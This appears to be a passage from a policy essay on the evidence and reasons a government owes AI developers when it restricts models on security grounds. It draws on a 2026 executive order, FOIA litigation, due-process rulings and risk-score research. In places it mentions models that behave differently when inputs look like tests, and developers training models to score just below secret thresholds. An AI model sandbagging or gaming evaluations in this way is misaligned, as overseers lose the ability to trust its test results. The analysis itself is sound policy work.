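| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The top row of the table matches the old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would require about 91% confidence to convict.

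On this view, an official can reasonably restrict a model that is probably harmless. A model that fails the imaginary catastrophe test from the previous section has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it is still the better choice if the disaster would be more than about 50 times as bad as a needless restriction.

A short restriction does less harm than a long one but also prevents less, so it doesn't always need less evidence. Suppose withdrawing a harmless model does 1 unit of harm a week, and a dangerous model would do 260 units in a year. If the dangerous model's harm is spread evenly, a week's withdrawal prevents 5 units, and the threshold for withdrawal is still a 16.7% chance that the model is dangerous. If attackers would do half the damage in the first week, before software companies could repair the flaws, a week's withdrawal prevents 130 units and the threshold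 drops below 0.8%. So a temporary measure can rest on weaker evidence when the harm would come early or be hard to reverse. The official also has to use the week to investigate. Otherwise she will know no more at the end of it, and the next week's withdrawal will be harder to defend because most of the early harm can no longer happen.

The formula also leaves out milder options. Suppose *p* is 20% and H is five times C. Leaving the model alone has an expected loss of 1.0C and withdrawing it 0.8C, so under the formula the model should be withdrawn. But if a stricter filter causes a loss of 0.1C and prevents 80% of the damage, its total expected loss is only 0.3C, so withdrawing the model would be a mistake.

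The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure *p* or H for a harm that has never happened. An official who sets H at 10,000 times C needs a probability of only 0.01% to justify a restriction, and it would be hard to show that the probability is lower for any capable model. She could then restrict whichever developer she liked. The best protection is to make her state her estimates and apply the same ones to similar models. She can do this without proof, and other people can criticise an estimate such as "I think there is a 5% chance that this model could shut down a hospital network".

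An emergency power in American drug law reflects most of these points. The health secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard". Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. He had to consider how severe and likely the harm would be during the ordinary procedure, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, and whether a milder measure would work. The statute requires prompt notice to the company and an expedited hearing. Similarly, the product rules behind the EU's AI Act let an authority postpone a hearing in an emergency, but the authority must still give its grounds.

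Some critics of the Trump administration want Congress to create a similar power for AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It proposes requiring disclosure and court review, and possibly letting Congress override the restriction.

### When the grounds are themselves dangerous

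Disclosing the grounds for restricting a model can be dangerous. A report that prints a working jailbreak helps readers repeat it. A test of hacking ability may use a real flaw that a hospital's software supplier hasn't repaired yet. A warning that foreign spies have gained access to a model may reveal how the government found out. And a developer that knows the exact score that triggers a restriction could train its model to score just below it.

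These are reasons to withhold particular facts, and an official can often explain her decision without them. She might say that testers got the model to take over a simulated power station in 12 of 40 attempts, without saying how. They are also weaker reasons for keeping the details from the developer, which needs them to fix the model. But if officials suspected one of the developer's employees of passing the model's weights to a foreign government, telling the company might warn the suspect.

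Even when the evidence really is dangerous, keeping it secret prevents anyone outside the government from noticing a bad test. Officials who have misread a result may then go on acting on it for months.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump built secrecy into the testing of AI models on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary review process based on it. As set out in the Federal Register (2026), the process works like this:

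1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model's hacking ability reaches a threshold that the agencies have set using the benchmark.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners".
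4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they get the model early.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, and it gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory. The final version states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence and that nobody can use it to enforce rights against the government in court.

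A designation under this order is the result of an evaluation whose test and threshold are both secret. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which abilities put it over the threshold. The order also doesn't require anyone to validate the benchmark against real attacks. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

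The agencies finished the detailed framework on time, at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies. Officials went through it with industry staff, including people from Nvidia, on 4 August. Semafor noted that companies the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to join a review process without seeing its rules.

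The White House has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark. It argues that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. If the benchmark were published, foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and the benchmark could end up in the training data of later models.

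The same case is harder to make for the framework, which contains the rules of the process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official did not claim that the framework would help an attacker. The official said that even if things are unclassified, the administration isn't going to "broadcast them to everyone", which doesn't explain why the framework should be withheld.

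### Is the review voluntary?

Critics on the left and right think the review is not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the order in effect set up compulsory preapproval. Its main evidence is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government requested a limited release, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The Center for American Progress quotes an 8 July report that the administration had since given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

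OpenAI might have agreed because it thought the request was sensible, and one case doesn't prove that companies feel unable to refuse. But Altman's comment suggests OpenAI would have preferred to launch, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control official, encouraged the same inference with his remark to Congress about his bureau's tools.

If the critics are right, developers have the disadvantages of a licensing system without its protections. A drug maker knows what it has to demonstrate and gets a list of deficiencies if it fails. An AI developer may have to satisfy officials whose standard it can't see, under an order that gives it no right to reasons or an appeal.

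Another worry is favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no public evidence that officials have done this, but the public would have no easy way to find out if they did.

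Secret rules favour the companies that have seen them, even if nobody intends this. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and that more than 25 organisations from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not done so by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

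### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records and requires agencies to justify withholding them. The group sent requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, the group asked for fast treatment because new models were already going through the review and the records would lose their value within weeks (Protect Democracy, 2026).

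On 15 September it narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did provide a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report from a small AI news site, describes the contents:

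| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 27 emails and a letter about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

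The government has a fairly good argument for withholding the partners' names. It says the names come from confidential customer lists and would be useful to a hacker who wanted early access to a powerful model. The dates show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

The government's position on the framework is harder to assess. It claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it can't release even one part separately. That is a strong claim about seven pages of rules that officials had discussed with private companies, and it fits poorly with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. The pages might describe the classified threshold, but the government could presumably black out that part and release the rest.

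The May draft is the only record of the programme's legal authority listed in the index, and the government is withholding it too. The public therefore can't see the administration's legal reasoning, although disclosing an argument about presidential power seems unlikely to help hackers. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report. A win for Protect Democracy would make the rules public but would not establish what the government owes a particular developer when it restricts a model.

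A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies adds some outside checks on the companies, but not on the government. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

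### Courts and secret security evidence

Judges have often dealt with governments that restricted a company or person on security grounds without showing their evidence. Three well-known cases from other fields concern what the affected party was entitled to know, though none involved a test score.

In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had answered the committee's questions and given a presentation, but nobody had told it what evidence it needed to rebut.

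In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this violated due process. The government had to tell Ralls about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret. The statute said that courts could not review the president's findings. The judges read this as barring review of his conclusion about national security, but not of the procedure he had used to reach it. The ruling gave Ralls a chance to respond but did not restore its wind farms, and the two sides settled in 2015.

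European judges went further in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because the United Nations had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In *Kadi* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that the authorities must give the person their reasons and, if he disputes them, prove at least one that is enough to support the measure. The Court found most of the allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but he had done so and the authorities had produced no evidence for any of them, so the freeze was unlawful.

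The Court did not demand full disclosure. A judge may look at secret evidence, decide whether the secrecy is justified, and consider a summary as a substitute. If the person could not answer some of the evidence, the judge can give it less weight. The Court also accepted that the authorities may freeze someone's assets without warning, since he could otherwise move the money first. Surprise is less necessary for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but advance warning of a restriction on a downloadable model might lead thousands of people to copy it.

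A restriction can fail once an outsider examines the reasons for it, as happened with Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker. In January 2021 the US Defense Department designated the company a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The department's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder had won an award from a Chinese ministry for his contribution to socialism. Some 500 other business people had won the same award. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras found that this was not substantial evidence of ties to the Chinese military and temporarily blocked the designation. The department dropped it two months later.

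Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and Contreras would have had much less to examine if the department had kept its explanation classified. *Ralls* would not have helped Xiaomi much then, because it covers only unclassified evidence. A government that classifies everything important can comply with *Ralls* without telling the company its reasons.

### The supply-chain designation

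Anthropic was already in court over a different security measure when the Fable 5 order arrived. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. The label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and was not based on an evaluation result. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not claim that Anthropic's model was insecure when he met the company in February.

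A federal district court in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still defending the designation in court in August.

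The two courts' decisions make it hard to predict how much protection *Ralls* gives an AI developer. A company's right to know why the government is acting against it seems secure enough, but a court may be slow to enforce that right while the government says national security is at stake.

### Disclosing part of the evidence

Governments and courts have developed several ways to let someone answer secret evidence without publishing it.

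The simplest is an unclassified summary, in which an official rewrites the evidence without the details that would reveal a source or a method. A federal appeals court considered this in *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), after the US government froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. The government had given the charity proper notice of only one of its three reasons. The court held that the Treasury should also have reduced the harm of using classified evidence, for example with a summary. But the judges had read the classified file and decided that these mistakes had not affected the result, so the designation stood.

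The quality of a summary depends on the official who writes it, and she has an interest in making the evidence sound convincing. A summary that said only "Credible reporting indicates that the model poses a serious cyber risk" would be useless. A developer could do much more with a version number, a type of task, a success rate and a comparison with other models, and an attacker usually couldn't learn from these details what to type.

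Another option is to show the full evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, who may not discuss it with the client. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have worked under rules of this kind, and British courts can appoint a special advocate to represent someone in closed hearings. But the lawyer can't ask the client whether the secret evidence has an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered this problem in a case about terrorism suspects under control orders, which confined them to their homes for much of the day. It ruled that the suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions, even if the rest stays secret.

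When the restricted product is an AI model, an engineer with a security clearance would be more useful than a lawyer with one, since the engineer could rerun the test and notice if the evaluator had used the wrong settings. The largest developers should be able to provide such an engineer because they already do classified work for the government. A start-up may have nobody with a clearance, so the government would need to clear someone quickly or provide an independent expert.

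Finally, a judge can read the evidence privately. This protects the secret well, and FOIA allows it, so the judge in the Protect Democracy case could quickly read all 60 pages. But a judge who hears only from the government will have trouble finding technical mistakes. She may not know that a model had extra tools during a test, or that a much weaker model would have passed it. Even after hearing from both sides, the Wisconsin justices who reviewed Eric Loomis's sentence couldn't get a clear explanation of a five-term equation.

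These methods work better together. The developer could get a summary immediately, its cleared engineer could examine the full result within days, and a judge could settle disputes about what the summary left out. The government can restrict the model first, so these steps don't have to delay an emergency measure.

### Export controls and judicial review

A developer that wants a court to order any of this faces an extra obstacle if the government uses export controls, as it did against Fable 5. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Xiaomi won its case under that law. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on procedure and judicial review, so a developer can't use Xiaomi's argument against an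 export control letter, however weak the evidence behind it.

Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that officials did something the statute plainly doesn't allow, though this rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this argument after the Commerce Department restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2022 that it was unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court has since compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A company can also disobey the order and defend itself when the government tries to punish it, but few would risk criminal penalties to get a hearing. FOIA still applies, although officials can withhold security records from a developer just as they did from Protect Democracy.

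A developer could still bring constitutional claims, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred them unless it says so clearly. It could rely on *Ralls*, where the statute also restricted judicial review, but it would first have to show that the government had taken away something the Constitution protects. Ralls could show this because it had already bought its wind farms. A developer could point to its existing contracts with customers, but the Supreme Court held more than a century ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The argument would be stronger for customers living in the United States, whom the June order also cut off if they were foreign nationals. If the developer won, the Commerce Department would have to hand over its unclassified evidence and consider a reply, but the judge would not decide whether the model was dangerous.

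## What a score shows about one person or one model

A developer that won access to the government's evidence would still have to ask what it shows about the developer's own model. Eric Loomis raised a similar question when he objected that COMPAS describes groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that it does, writing in *State v. Loomis* that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend". The court still let judges see the scores, although it is not obvious how a figure about other people helps a judge decide about Loomis.

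### Group rates and individual risk

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to quantify this problem for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool that sorts violent offenders into nine risk categories. Hart, a psychologist, was later Jeffrey Ewert's expert witness in Canada. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reprints the data, which cover 618 offenders, 192 of whom were violent again. In the middle category, 41 of 116 people reoffended, or 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. But for a single member of that category, Hart and colleagues calculated an interval of 3% to 91%. They concluded that errors this large made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and critics of risk scores in psychology and law have often cited their work.

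The calculation was wrong. Hart and colleagues used a formula, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, for calculating a range for a group's true reoffending rate from the size of a sample and the share of it that reoffended. They left the share at 35% but entered a sample size of one. Imrey and Dawid point out that nobody can observe 35% of a person reoffending, and that changing the sample size can't change what the data are about. Outcomes from 116 people are evidence about the rate in their category, and a smaller sample would only be worse evidence about the same rate.

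Correcting the mistake does not make 35% the right figure for each member of the category. Imrey and Dawid distinguish a person's *individualised* risk, which is the average for people who share his recorded characteristics, from his *individual* risk, which is his own chance of reoffending. A risk tool gives only the individualised figure. More data can make that figure arbitrarily precise, but can't turn it into the person's individual risk.

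To show why, they imagine two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the remaining 40% never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Even following a million people would not tell her which population she was studying if she saw only one outcome for each person. She would have to observe the same people several times, because in the second population each person would do the same thing every time. Doctors can estimate an individual's risk of migraine or epileptic seizures this way, but nobody can repeatedly release the same man under the same conditions to see how often he attacks someone.

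Telling a judge that a defendant's risk is 35% is therefore misleading, though she may still have a good reason to use the figure. If courts detain people from categories with high rates of violence and release people from categories with low rates, there will be less violence and less needless detention, even if nobody can say which detentions prevented an attack. This justifies the policy to the public, but it is a less satisfying answer to a man in the middle category, who is more likely than not to be harmless and wants to know why he in particular should be locked up.

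Imrey and Dawid take no side on whether courts should use these tools, and they list some better objections. Two sound tools can put the same man in different categories, and there may be no objective reason to prefer either. Developers often estimate a tool's precision from the same people whose records they used to build it, which makes the tool look more precise than it is. A tool built in a city may fail in the countryside, and any tool can go out of date. A defendant can raise all these objections only if he knows which tool the officials used and whom they compared him with.

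### Evidence about this bus

Philosophers have looked for the difference between group evidence and individual evidence in cases about past events, where there is a fact to get right. In a standard example, a bus causes an accident, and a witness identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. She is right about 70% of the time, and a court can find against the company on her word. Now suppose there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically won't find against the company on that basis, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both cases. Enoch and Fisher write in *Sense and “Sensitivity”* that judges and scholars often treat group evidence as inadmissible, even when it is as probative as evidence about the individual.

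Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the market-share evidence lacks a causal connection to the accident. If the witness is right, the colour of the bus helped cause her testimony, whereas the accident had nothing to do with how many buses the company owns. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject the causal theory of knowledge behind her account but agree that evidence must be connected to the truth. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, so the court would not have blamed it, but Blue Bus's market share would still have been 70%.

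Their other main example is a stadium event attended by about 1,000 people, only ten of whom bought tickets. John attended, so there is a 99% chance that he is a gatecrasher. But a court that convicted him on this figure would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children to live under, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second and consider any other choice a kind of fetishism. They defend the law's attitude by appealing to incentives. If John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one. The law professor Michael Pardo has replied that courts should care about a finding's safety, meaning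 whether it could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

A recidivism score has the same weakness as the market share. Two men with identical records get the same score, even if one of them has firmly decided never to commit another crime. This is a reason to let that man show what he has done since the last entry in his record, such as holding down a job or finishing treatment, and to take that evidence seriously even if it's not among the tool's inputs. It is not a reason to prefer a judge's intuition to the software, because a judge who predicts from the record alone makes the same mistake.

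### Who should bear the cost of a prediction

The man in the middle category might accept that the policy reduces violence and still object that he is paying for what other people did. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, thinks this objection is what the "right to be treated as an individual" should protect. She doesn't read the right as a ban on statistics. She reads it as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the law, so that crimes committed by people like him do not weaken his protection against extra scrutiny or punishment. Any factor that officials use to predict crime must then meet three conditions:

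- People can deliberately control it.
- They can know that officials use it, and roughly how.
- Any extra burden it places on people who can't avoid it is outweighed by benefits to those same people.

On the COMPAS violence scale, a history of breaking supervision rules might pass, but age does not. Many other common inputs would also fail. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, mentions tools that raise a person's score because of parental neglect or domestic violence, so someone can be treated as more dangerous for having been a victim. Letting scores count only in a defendant's favour wouldn't fully satisfy Jorgensen, because the people left with high scores would mostly be disadvantaged already, and the majority could ignore a system that no longer burdened it.

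Some writers object to prediction more generally. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, starts from Jorgensen's work but argues that punishing people based on predictions is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. Ravid, in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law* (2026), objects that risk tools turn an autonomous person into a "predicted object".

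A tool that meets Jorgensen's conditions will usually predict less accurately, because it leaves out age and other factors people can't control. She doubts that the remaining factors would predict street crime well enough for the tool to be worth using. The thought experiment about one's children raises a difficulty for her conditions, because a parent might well prefer a court that considers age if it jails fewer harmless people. But a parent who knows that her son is young, poor and from a neighbourhood with many arrests could reasonably choose differently, since his chance of being wrongly jailed may be much higher than average.

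### Testing the model itself

An evaluator can put an AI model in the same situation again and again, which nobody can do with a defendant. Imrey and Dawid say that an estimate of individual risk requires such repeated observations. The model that users receive can also be an exact copy of the one tested, whereas no two offenders are identical. This kind of test also produces sensitive evidence, because a model that couldn't break into a network would probably have failed. By contrast, claiming that a model is dangerous because most models of its size can hack is like making a claim against Blue Bus based on its market share.

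The gap between group and individual is therefore much narrower for a model, but a small test still leaves a lot of doubt. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models finished a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts in one case and 6 of 10 in another. Wilson's formula applies properly here, because each attempt is a real observation of the model in question. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical and show what ten times as many attempts would add:

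| Successful attempts | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

If one model succeeded in six of ten attempts at an attack and another in three of ten, an official could not confidently say that the first is better at it. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. With 100 attempts each, success rates of 60% and 30% would be strong evidence of a difference.

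Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the official wants to know. A single success is enough to show that a model can complete the simulated attack. If the rule is that a model must not succeed more than half the time, neither result with ten attempts is enough to tell whether the model meets it. The official may also care about an attacker who can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, that attacker would succeed at least once 97% of the time at a 30% success rate, and about two-thirds of the time at 11%, the bottom of the interval. A wide interval is less of a reason to hesitate in this case, unless a failed attempt would alert the network's defenders.

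If an evaluator runs the model 1,000 times against one simulated company, the official will know very precisely how often it succeeds there, but not how it performs on other networks. Testing 50 networks 20 times each would be more informative for the same number of runs. The official should interpret a low score with particular care, because a model can fail if the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time, or if it behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. It might have failed under those conditions whether or not it was dangerous, so the failure is not sensitive evidence of safety.

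### From the test to harm in the world

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, but it is a real event involving people who have been released. A model's success in a simulated network harms nobody, so before it can justify a restriction, someone has to argue that people who want to do damage will have access to the model, that they can get past its safeguards, that real networks are similar enough to the simulated one, and that the attackers couldn't do the same damage without the model.

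A simple formula shows how much depends on that last point. Leaving aside any attackers whom the model encourages to try in the first place,

extra break-ins = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it).

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts in a year and succeed in 30% of them with the model's help. If 28% would have succeeded anyway with other tools, the model causes 4 extra break-ins. If only 5% would have, it causes 50. The model's test result is the same in both cases, so an evaluation report that gives only that result omits most of what the official needs.

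Reasons for restricting a particular model should therefore cover at least four things. They should specify the version, because a developer can change a model's behaviour with further training or a new setting. They should describe the safeguards, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, and a test with the filters off shows little about what the public could do with Fable 5. They should identify the users, because a few vetted security firms and millions of anonymous customers pose different risks even with the same model. They should also address marginal capability, as Anthropic tried to do with its tests of weaker models.

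A hypothetical finding could state all four in a few lines: "The June version, with its filters on, took over our simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts by a tester with no hacking experience. The best model that anyone can already download succeeded in 0 of 10. The developer plans to offer the new version to the general public." Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, which is still below 31%, the low end of the new model's range. The developer could check every part of this finding, and might reply that the tester had more experience than reported or that another downloadable model does better.

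With the version and settings, a developer can also compare its treatment with another's. Villasenor and Foggo want risk tools to be consistent, so that defendants with substantially identical profiles do not receive materially different assessments. A government could apply the same principle to models, but only if its reports describe the models and tests well enough for someone to see when two cases are alike.

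### How an undisclosed error rate can decide the case

Evaluators sometimes use a single flag, such as "high risk", to summarise the argument linking a test result to harm. What the flag shows about a particular model depends on how often the test gives false alarms.

Consider a hypothetical test that flags 90% of dangerous models, and suppose that 5% of all models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. The other 950 are harmless, and the test will flag some of those too:

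| False alarm rate | Harmless models flagged | All models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| 50% | 475 | 520 | 8.7% |

If leaving a dangerous model in use is five times as bad as restricting a harmless one, an official should restrict a model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 16.7%. She should then restrict the flagged model if the test's false alarm rate is below about 24%, so she should restrict it at a rate of 10% but not at 50%. She can't tell which decision is right from a report that the test "detects 90% of dangerous models," even if that figure is accurate.

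A false alarm rate of 50% is plausible. If evaluators count every working piece of attack code as a sign of danger, they will flag many models that add nothing to what attackers already have. They can roughly estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on older models that the public has used for years. If the test flags most of those models, and nobody has used them to cause the harm in question, a flag on a new model is weak evidence that it is dangerous. This check works better for common harms such as fraud than for catastrophes.

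The 5% is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10% of models were dangerous, a model flagged by the test with a 50% false alarm rate would have a 16.7% chance of being dangerous. The official should therefore say what proportion she assumed and whether a different assumption would change her decision.

Even the 32% figure describes the whole group of models that the test flags, and a developer may have evidence that sets its own model apart. If it produces logs that are three times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, the chance that its model is dangerous falls from 32% to about 14%, which is below the threshold. Jorgensen suggests that evidence used to justify harming someone should be resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to bring the probability below the required level. An official can find out how resilient a flag is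 by telling the developer what caused it and considering the developer's response.

### Defendants and developers

Imrey and Dawid, Enoch and colleagues, and Jorgensen all write about people or companies accused of something, and none of them discusses what a government owes the developer of a dangerous AI model. Jorgensen comes closest when she contrasts street crime with white-collar crime. She thinks prediction is easier to justify for financial fraud because fraud is more predictable, each offence has more victims, and the suspects tend to be well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. She considers the case against secret predictors much weaker for this kind of crime.

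A large AI developer resembles her white-collar suspect, since it has money and lawyers, and a failure of its model could hurt many people. The developer's losses from a restriction would also be mostly commercial. Losing a month of sales is less serious than spending six years in prison, and money can make up for much of the loss, though a start-up might go out of business before it was compensated. Sabera's objection doesn't apply to a restriction meant only to prevent harm, because such a restriction doesn't punish the developer for what its model might do. A government could therefore restrict a model on evidence that would be too weak to imprison someone.

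The developer also knows far more about its model than the government does, whereas a defendant knows his own life but can't find out how thousands of people with similar records behaved. It is therefore reasonable to expect the developer to produce evidence, and American companies, unlike people, have no privilege against self-incrimination. But the developer's knowledge also makes specific reasons more useful to it. If officials tell a developer exactly which prompt got past the filter, its engineers may be able to fix the problem the same day, whereas a defendant who learns that his youth raised his score can't do anything about it.

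Tests of a model can be rerun, so there is less excuse for leaving a dispute about it unresolved. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagree about what Fable 5 can do, they can run the prompts again with a neutral expert. No experiment could show what Loomis would have done on probation. A rerun also can't show what users would have done with a withdrawn model, but it can settle many disputes about what the model does and whether a repair works.

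The main argument for withholding test details from developers is that they could cheat. Jorgensen borrows a useful account in which this is a real problem only when the measure is loosely connected to what officials care about and people can easily change their result without changing what it is supposed to measure. Studying for a law school entrance test is mostly harmless, because practice in careful reading makes someone a better law student. Similarly, officials should want a developer to know a hacking test if the only way to pass is to remove the model's ability to hack, but they should keep the puzzles secret if the developer can pass by training the model to fail those 50 puzzles. They could still name the abilities that concern them and the result that would trigger a restriction.

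The comparison with a defendant also leaves out the people who use the model. When a judge imprisons someone, the prisoner's family suffers too, but a restriction on a popular model can affect millions of people who are not parties to the dispute. Some of them may care more about the outcome than the developer does. Legion LegalTech, for example, feared for its survival, while Anthropic could expect to sell other models in the meantime. Users also know things the developer doesn't, such as whether a hospital has a substitute for the model it relies on. A government that hears only from the developer may therefore underestimate the harm a restriction would do.

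The June 2026 order had another problem, closer to the one Loomis complained about. Whatever officials knew about Fable 5, they barred people from it by nationality. Legion's developers in Canada lost access because they belonged to a group that also includes foreign spies, though no one claimed they had done anything suspicious. They could not readily change their nationality, so it would fail Jorgensen's first condition. However, she wrote her conditions for criminal law, and a government may have more freedom to treat foreigners differently when it controls exports. Better tests of the model could not have answered the developers' complaint, because the generalisation was about them.

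## Whether explanations and warnings improve decisions

Supporters of a duty to give reasons expect it to help officials judge how far to trust a score, and to help the people or companies those officials restrict find mistakes in it. Research in courts and online experiments has mostly found little or no benefit to officials. The evidence about affected parties, which comes from individual cases and outsiders' attempts to reconstruct scores, gives the duty more support.

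### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended keeping nonviolent offenders with low scores out of jail and prison, and they raised the top of the recommended range for sex offenders with high scores. Judges could still ignore the guidelines.

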